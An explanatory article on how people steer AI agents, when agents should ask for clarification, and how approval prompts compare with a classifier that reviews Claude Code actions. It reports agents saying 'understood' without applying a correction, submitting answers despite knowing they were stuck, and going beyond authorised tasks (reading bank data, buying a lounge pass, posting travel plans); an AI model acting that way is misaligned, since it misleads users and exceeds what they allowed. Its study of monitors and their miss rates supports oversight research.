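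At the end, the person can check the answer against a record of the agent's steps, or ask follow-up questions. A question that requires more work starts a new round of planning.

People can run several tasks at once, each in its own session, and a marker shows which sessions need attention. The system regularly saves each session's state so people can resume it later. A plan is a single sequence of steps and can't branch.

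### What simulated and real users did

The developers first tested Magentic-UI with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants in which each question has one correct answer. The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model, and the other was GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving the question.

| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
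|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Same model with a written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

A little help improved results a lot, but not all of the gain came from steering. The simulated user also supplied the final answer when the agent didn't give one, which happened on 18% of questions in the version with the written plan.

Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in without waiting for a question. This assumes that real people give advice as good as the simulated user's. Few people have a worked solution in front of them, and in *Plan-Then-Execute* people who edited good plans made them worse. A simulated user with a fixed answer also never changes its mind or gets tired. The experiment therefore can't show whether steering helps people get what they want when their preferences are unclear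 or still forming.

The developers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Everyone ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the 12 said they would like to use it frequently.

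Seven people edited a plan before the run, usually to add a preference. Ten changed something during the run, with mixed success. One said the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do" and didn't adapt when they added an option. Four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, especially when a mistake had happened while they weren't watching. Three found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change.

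Some people noticed the agent's mistakes but didn't correct them. One got five of the six recipes and called that "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and trusted the result anyway. A harness that treats silence as approval would have wrongly recorded both runs as free of mistakes.

The study used everyday errands that the researchers chose, so it provides little evidence about how people steer work they care about. It also didn't measure whether the system saved anyone time. The tests took place in April and May 2025, and current models are much more capable.

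### When the request changes halfway

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents adapt to three kinds of interruption. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a mistake in the request, and a retraction removes a requirement. The researchers used 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They had a model rewrite each request so the agent would normally need the later message to get the right answer, and they checked the results by hand.

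For each task, an agent first worked on the incomplete or mistaken request without interruption. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the user's message, and let the agent continue from the page it was on. They graded both runs against the final request. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models:

| Interruption | Success without the message | Success with the message | Average actions without and with it |
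|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 11.1 and 10.1 |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 16.3 and 12.0 |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 20.2 and 12.1 |

Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. After an addition, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks by then, and only 55% after another twenty actions. On short web tasks like these, an agent that hasn't acted on a correction fairly soon probably won't, so it makes sense to check on it early.

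The interruptions did little harm. Additions made Opus write 8% more text, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Revisions and retractions shortened Opus's runs, probably because it stopped pursuing a request that was wrong or too narrow. Of the 165 tasks, additions ruined one to five that the agent would otherwise have completed, depending on the model, and retractions ruined five to ten.

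An agent can accept a correction without carrying it out. In one example, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent had entered a starting point in central Pittsburgh, the user asked it to start from Randyland, an art museum, instead. In the failed run, the agent never changed the "From" field, so it reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it edited the field and recalculated the route before answering. A reply such as "understood" is therefore poor evidence that the agent has applied a change, and it is better to check the page, file or calculation that should have changed.

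In another test, the original requests needed up to three corrections. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Every message contained something the agent needed to know, so these results don't mean that people should interrupt more often.

Sending a message later in the run didn't consistently lower the success rate. When Zou and colleagues moved the message from 20% to 80% of the way through, Opus's success rate rose from 47% to 57%, while Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42%. But these runs were short, and the agent had little to undo. The study also didn't compare these runs with ones in which the agent had the full request from the start, so it doesn't measure how much worse a late correction is than a better brief. All six models date from 2025.

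### How often people step in

Users correct agents much more often than they interrupt them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected the work, rejected it or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

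Most people had little reason to interrupt because they didn't have to wait long. Half of the turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, and 90% ended within a minute and a half. An overnight loop has far fewer pauses between turns, so a person who wants the same influence has to interrupt it or schedule checkpoints.

Most corrections also didn't change the goal. The most common type of user, which Baumann and colleagues call the "expert nitpicker", kept the same goal and objected to details. Users redirected the goal in about 5% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8% of other sessions. These figures are rough because a language model classified the sessions and the programmers were early adopters who had volunteered their logs.

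Experienced users seem to interrupt agents more than new users do, even though they give agents more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study of Claude Code use that Anthropic published in early 2026. New users interrupted about 5% of work steps, and experienced users about 9%. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

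Part of the change may come from the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as published in The Greek Courier, points out that Claude Code then asked for approval of every action by default, and some users may simply have taken a while to change this. The study also found that interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so giving agents more freedom doesn't always mean intervening more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a different default for most plans, so the figures for new users may already be out of date.

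People mainly decide what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made around 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A typical session had four turns, and each message from the user set off about ten actions.

When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic suggests that part of the value of expertise is the ability to steer the agent back on course. However, its measure of expertise took into account whether the user corrected the agent, so some of the link between expertise and steering comes from how expertise was measured.

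All these figures come from coding agents, mostly used by programmers. Programmers can often see from an error message or a failed test that something needs correcting. In research or writing, a person may have to read for an hour before finding a reason to step in.

### Four interventions in fourteen hours

The sea-temperature project is a detailed record of light steering over a much longer run. Chen, Meng and colleagues list four interventions in 13 hours and 52 minutes:

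1. At the start, a person supplied the brief. It asked for a four-page paper on a machine-learning method for climate research, using an ordinary computer.
2. After the study on synthetic data, a person sent the agent back to choose a new hypothesis and asked for stronger evidence. They also allowed it to install a package for reading real ocean data.
3. While the agent was writing the paper, a person told it that references didn't count towards the page limit. It had been about to squeeze them into the four pages.
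4. After looking at the draft, a person asked for missing related work and figures.

The first of these is direction and the last is feedback from a review, so only the other two are steering in the narrower sense. The page-limit correction took one sentence and could have gone in the brief. Changing to real data took much more time. The change began after almost 8 hours, of which the second round had taken 6 hours and 6 minutes. The agent had strictly avoided outside packages in the first round, and it might have turned to real data sooner if it had been allowed to use them. But the person may have needed to see the finished study to realise that synthetic data wasn't convincing enough.

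The count of four interventions is also low, because it leaves out an extra round of checking that a person ordered after the agent had written the paper, and later editing with another model. The number of interventions is a poor measure of their size, since one message redirected nearly half of the run.

### Patching the work or starting again

The change to real data is the hardest kind of correction, one that contradicts hours of earlier work. The agent can patch what it has, return to the point before the mistake, or start again with a new brief. Patching looks like the least work, but the old assumption may survive in places nobody thinks to check, as the old starting point did in the map's "From" field.

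When a stage fails its review in the sea-temperature system, the managing agent marks the later tasks as superseded, deletes the results that are no longer valid, and returns to an earlier stage with a written critique. The final round of checking also looked for outdated numbers in the paper, including those from the synthetic study and from code the agent had since fixed. A script then compared 77 numerical claims with the saved results, and all of them matched. This check was possible because the project kept its results in files. Outdated arguments are harder to find, because a script cannot detect a paragraph that makes sense only under the old hypothesis.

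Whether to patch the work or redo it depends on how much of it relies on the assumption that has changed. Suppose the manager decides after 30 studies to leave out hospitals. The agent can remove those studies, recalculate the totals and check whether any conclusions depended on them, so a patch is enough. Suppose instead that the company can't afford to cut hours, and the manager now wants to know about fitting 40 hours into four days. The original brief excluded those schedules, so the agent searched for the wrong studies and judged them by the wrong question. An edited report would read well but have little evidence behind it. The agent should search again, although it can keep the manager's preferences about the outline and its notes on covering fixed opening hours.

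Before choosing between patching the work and returning to an earlier state, the person can ask the agent to list everything that depends on the old assumption. If the list is short and easy to check, a patch is reasonable. If the agent can't produce a convincing list, going back is safer, provided the harness saved a state from before the mistake. The person may have to insist on going back, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied rarely abandoned a bad idea and started again by themselves.

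A restart works best in a new session with a rewritten brief. The old session's context still contains the original instruction and hours of reasoning based on it, which can lead the agent back to the original direction. The new brief should include the correction and the lessons from the failed attempt, or the agent may repeat the same mistakes.

Throwing work away is also less wasteful than it feels, because an agent's hours usually cost less than a person's. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, only 59% of agent-written code made it into the saved versions of the projects, mostly because people chose to leave the rest out. When it isn't clear whether a patch will work, the person can run the old and new versions as separate branches and keep the old one until the new one is good enough to replace it.

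## When an agent should stop and ask

An agent can sometimes avoid a late correction by asking a question first. In the sea-temperature project, the agent might have reached real data much sooner if it had asked about outside packages. One well-chosen question can save hours of work, but an agent that asks about everything can take up more of a person's time than doing the job by hand would.

### The expected-cost rule

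The usual rule for deciding when to ask goes back to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this help and, based on that estimate, did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar without asking.

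Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if they don't. LookOut averages the two, weighted by the probability of each case, and picks the option with the highest average. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't, while doing nothing is worth 0 if they want it and 1 if they don't. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, because the question is a small nuisance. LookOut should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and open the calendar when it is above 80%.

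An agent in a loop already has a task, so it usually chooses between asking and continuing with its best guess. The rule then becomes:

**Ask if the chance of a wrong guess × the cost of a wrong guess > the cost of interrupting.**

Suppose a wrong guess would waste three hours and a question would take ten minutes of someone's time. If the chance of a wrong guess is 20%, the expected loss from guessing is 36 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent estimates the chance at 2%, the expected loss is only 3.6 minutes, so it should proceed without asking. The break-even point is 10 divided by 180, or about 5.6%.

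This calculation assumes that the answer removes the error and that an hour of the agent's time matters as much as an hour of the person's. If wasting three hours of computing is only as bad as wasting 18 minutes of the person's time, even the 20% risk amounts to an expected loss of 3.6 minutes. The expected loss is much larger if the person needs the work by morning, or if the wrong guess leads the agent to send an email it can't take back.

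Some interruptions are also more disruptive than others. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse when someone is concentrating on another task. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with longer emails, and withdrew its question if nobody answered. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. An unsure agent can similarly take a smaller step that is useful whatever the answer is.

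A more recent version of the rule also helps the agent choose which question to ask. *Value of Information* (2026) estimates how much the answer to each question would improve the agent's decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. If no question scores above zero, the agent acts without asking. On this view, a question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is.

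Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also allow for the user correcting the result afterwards. Their method has a language model list several things the user might mean, simulate the user's answers, and score the actions that would follow. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the method asked less when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, because the correction supplied the same information.

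### Searching and working while waiting

An agent can often look for the answer itself, and asking doesn't have to stop the work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, such as a manager whose agents each handle a purchase. If one agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, it can search old orders, ask the manager, or work on comparing prices.

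Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old orders contain the answer, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for the manager to reply. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question.

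Whether an agent should ask or search also depends on the other agents, because a question it could answer by searching may delay one that only the manager can answer. In simulations, a policy that accounted for these delays cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. Wang, Liu and Wang assume that agents know how likely a search is to succeed, but real agents would have to estimate this.

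### When the agent's estimate is wrong

If an agent puts the chance of a wrong guess at 2% when it is really 20%, guessing instead of asking saves the person ten minutes but wastes an expected 36. Agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, whichever of three methods it used to report its confidence.

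These figures suggest that agents will ask too rarely if they rely on their own confidence. They don't directly measure the error in the asking rule, because agents fail for many reasons besides misunderstanding the request. Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate estimates by telling the agent to look for bugs in the work. A person could similarly ask the agent to make the best case against a doubtful assumption.

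Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason, apparently because they used the time to improve their answer to the question as they had first understood it. SmartPause pauses when the system is uncertain, so it depends on a good estimate of uncertainty. A permission prompt can stop an agent even when it is confident.

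### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents know when to ask. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, released it in April 2026. They took 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and hid, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each task.

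One database task is to count "quick pit stops", but quick is not defined. Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. Most gaps in a task appear only once the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without looking.

The agent can call a tool named ask_human, which stands in for a well-informed colleague. A language model compares the agent's question with a list of the hidden gaps. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

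The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

- Precision is the number of relevant questions divided by the number of questions asked.
- Recall is the number of gaps resolved divided by the number of gaps in the task.
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions are relevant, and each resolves a different gap. The agent's recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

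The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must decide whether to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, must decide whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
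| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models passed 67% to 91% of the tasks when they had full information, but 1% to 39% when they had to decide whether to ask. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked more questions about the databases, but many were too broad. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

The scoring makes the fall look steeper because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, and the chances are independent, it finds all four in only about 14% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. The results therefore show how agents handle gaps they can't fill by guessing, but not how common such gaps are in ordinary work.

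Agents can learn to ask better questions. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On these figures alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. At the end of each task, the model was also rewarded for the share of gaps it had found. Its Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training on either kind of task also improved its questions on the other, so it had learned something more general than which database terms tend to be vague.

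Newer models score much higher on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. On its leaderboard in December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%. Changes in the test setup may explain part of the improvement, because some older models also score higher there than in the original paper. Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 24% across both kinds of task to 38.3%. Fable 5.2 still scored about twice that higher figure, and Opus 4.6 was among the best models in April.

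The harness also affects whether a model asks questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial and open-source harnesses in May and found that some discouraged questions once the agent had started building. Better instructions and a separate tool for asking raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5 in Codex from 7% to 53%, but that of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded strongly to being told it *must* ask, while Claude Code improved more when the instructions stopped it from treating patterns in the existing code as an answer.

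### When the answer arrives

A wrong guess does more harm as the agent builds on it. If an agent has spent 30 steps filling a table by calendar quarter, learning that the user meant fiscal quarters helps less than it would have at step two. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much the user's answer can still help. If 60% of the answer's possible value depends on steps the agent has already taken and can't undo, at most 40% of that value remains.

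To measure the effect, they removed information from tasks in three benchmarks and supplied it at a chosen point in each run. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the results show the value of the information separately from the agent's skill at asking. The table gives the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. The percentages in the headings measure progress through a run of normal length.

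| Missing information | Kind of task | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Goal | Coding | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, such as which data to use | Short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Input | Coding | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, such as a rule or limit | Coding | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

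Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a run. This is roughly true of the short tool-use tasks, where success had already fallen to 50% when the answer arrived 30% of the way through the run. But in coding, even an answer near the end was much better than none. They also warn that a late answer can be worse than no answer, but the clearest example is a drop in success from 33% to 25% for answers about inputs, a difference of about two of 28 combinations of model and task.

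Each row covers only 18 to 31 such combinations, and some of the coding agents did better with a delayed answer than with full information from the start, probably by chance. The third benchmark, set in a simulated company, was too hard to show much about timing. Zou and colleagues, who interrupted agents on short web tasks, also found no consistent penalty for later messages. The safest conclusion is that early answers are usually better, and how much better depends on how much work relies on the guess.

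Most of the gaps in HiL-Bench became visible only during the work, so an agent shouldn't be expected to ask everything at the start. It makes sense for the agent to confirm the goal before the first substantial step, then look for missing inputs and ask about them soon if it can't find them.

Models in the study didn't follow this pattern. In 300 sessions where they could ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude, so asking more often didn't guarantee better results. The models also differ in other ways, and all of them are now old.

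### Models, harnesses and missing rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that separates the effects of the model from those of the harness. It tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Each combination was attempted three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

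No one replied when an agent asked for clarification. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. These are the results for the complete version and for the versions with missing information:

| What was missing | Completed the task | Followed the rules | Did both | Did both, estimated with replies |
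|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal often stopped the work, which gave the agent a reason to ask. When a constraint was missing, agents finished the task as often as before, usually broke the rule, and seldom asked about it. This comparison is harsh, because the benchmark enforced rules that it had removed from the instructions, so agents had no way of knowing them. It still shows why a person should state prohibitions in the brief and not rely on the agent to ask.

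How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. When information was unclear or missing, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Most of the variation between harnesses comes from NullClaw, so the result doesn't show that harnesses generally matter more than models.

No harness was best for every model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's average success rate by 8.6 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Someone who needs an agent to ask at the right time should therefore test the exact model and harness they plan to use, with requests that deliberately leave out some information.

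### Questions about facts and questions about preferences

HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice missing facts. Trinh and colleagues accepted a gap only if it had one objective answer, such as the exact separator to put between two words, and rejected any whose answer was as vague as "use an appropriate separator". This let them score the agent's questions automatically and train a model on them, but it also excluded matters of taste. Nobody can list the right answer to "which of these findings matters most to you?" before the person has decided, so a high score on HiL-Bench doesn't show that an agent will ask that question.

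A preference question is harder to notice because the agent can finish the task without asking it. A query about quick pit stops needs a number, and an agent that looks for one can find that it's missing. But an agent writing the four-day-week report can put either staff wellbeing or customer waiting times first, and both versions will read well. Missing constraints in AM-Bench caused a similar problem, since the agents could finish without them. To notice a preference question, the agent has to recognise that it has made a choice, that a reasonable person might have chosen differently, and that the difference matters to the reader.

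A question about preferences is also harder to phrase. "Should the report be concise or thorough?" invites the answer "both", because it doesn't mention what the person would have to give up. The person may also have no preference yet, like AcCoRD's simulated runner who had never heard of carbon-plated shoes. The expected-cost rule is then hard to apply, because the agent can't calculate the chance of going against a preference that doesn't exist.

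*Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a simple way to separate the two cases. In a study about shopping for a sweater, participants were first asked a direct question, such as which neckline they preferred. Those who couldn't answer saw some relevant content and could then state a preference or say that they didn't care. An agent can also start with a direct question and show examples only if the person can't answer it.

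Examples often bring out preferences that people wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) tested interfaces that put prompts into the work itself, in the form of questions, alternatives and blank spaces. Over 36 sessions, participants responded to 139 of the 330 prompts they saw. They rated the origin of 169 preferences and said 63% came from seeing a prompt rather than from something already on their minds. These are self-reports, and they can't show whether a prompt revealed a preference or created it.

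An agent can show two alternatives instead of asking what someone prefers. For the four-day-week report, it could write the opening paragraph twice from the same evidence, once about staff and once about customers, and ask the manager which is more useful. The two versions should differ in only one important way, or the manager's choice won't show which difference mattered. Limiting the comparison to two should also make the choice quicker. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people decided faster when they compared options than when they rated them one at a time, and that they took longer when they had more options to judge.

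Offering alternatives can also make smaller risks worth asking about. If the manager can compare two paragraphs in two minutes, the break-even point for a three-hour mistake falls from 5.6% to 1.1%. The agent that put the chance of a wrong guess at 2%, and so expected to lose 3.6 minutes, should now ask. Writing the second paragraph takes extra computing, but much less than rewriting the whole report.

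However, the alternatives the agent offers can influence the answer. A manager who sees only staff and customers may pick one and never think about weekend cover. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) warns that suggestions shape people's preferences as well as helping to express them. It recommends presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people mark a preference as tentative. The agent should accept "neither" and "I'm not sure" as answers. It can show the manager a new pair of paragraphs once it has read more of the studies.

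## Approving actions one at a time

A request for approval, unlike a question, is required by a rule, so the agent has to make it even when its next step is clear. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent must request approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that a single instruction to reorganise the login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

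### When, who, what and where

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a shared approval service for all of an organisation's agents. It settles four things about each request. For an agent that wants to pay a £9,000 invoice, they might look like this:

| Dimension | What it settles | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| When | Which conditions call for a person | Any payment over £5,000 |
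| Who | Which person or role is responsible | The manager whose department placed the order |
| What | What kind of input the person gives | Approve or reject |
| Where | Which channel carries the request | A Slack message, because the payment is due today |

The agent sends the service the state of the task, the proposed action, its confidence and any limits that apply. The service checks these against a rubric. If no condition requires a person, it can return a decision automatically. Otherwise it finds the right person, sends them the request and returns their decision to the agent.

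The usual reasons to require approval are that an action is hard to undo, costs a lot or affects other people. Cheng and Cheng add low confidence, unfamiliar situations and legal requirements. The type of action only roughly indicates whether these reasons apply. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Participants were wary of deletion but also considered whether they could restore what they lost. The researchers recommend that a prompt show whether and how the person can reverse the action.

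Cheng and Cheng suggest, in a design they do not test, that repeated approvals of similar actions may show which decisions the service can safely automate. But Salerno and colleagues found that interviewees clicked through familiar prompts when they were tired or in a hurry, and about a third of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. A long run of approvals can therefore reflect inattentive review as well as safe actions.

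### What the request shows

Many approval prompts show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in 31 of the 290 reports it studied. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people's approval decisions improve when the interface shows them more. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The tool and the recipient are allowed, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction.

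| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

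Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 points more. Better requests also take longer to read, so fifty decisions would take about 28 minutes with the last interface and 14 with the first.

### The study of 1,053 testers

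In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. In this mode, a second model, the *classifier*, reviews actions in place of the user. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Anthropic supported the change with a controlled study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

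The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and these testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and let 110 through. The testers would therefore have stopped almost no commands that the classifier missed.

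The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to protect, or more careful because they knew that someone was assessing them. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in employees'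 sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 errands. Seven of the agent's actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. They saw few prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series. The tasks and participants also differed, so the two studies can't show which difference mattered most.

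People may also have welcomed some of what Yan counts as a failure. The task didn't include phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 30 of the 34 people let the agent do it. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

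These percentages describe flagged sessions, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. Users also were not randomly assigned to a mode. If people chose manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study, but it is weaker evidence that auto mode causes less harm.

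### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. One likely reason is that a plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, which the user has an opinion about. A plan also usually arrives before the work begins, while a request to run a command interrupts something else.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but the answers suggest that developers mostly step in to correct the agent's understanding of the task or its approach.

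Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully before approving them. Of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

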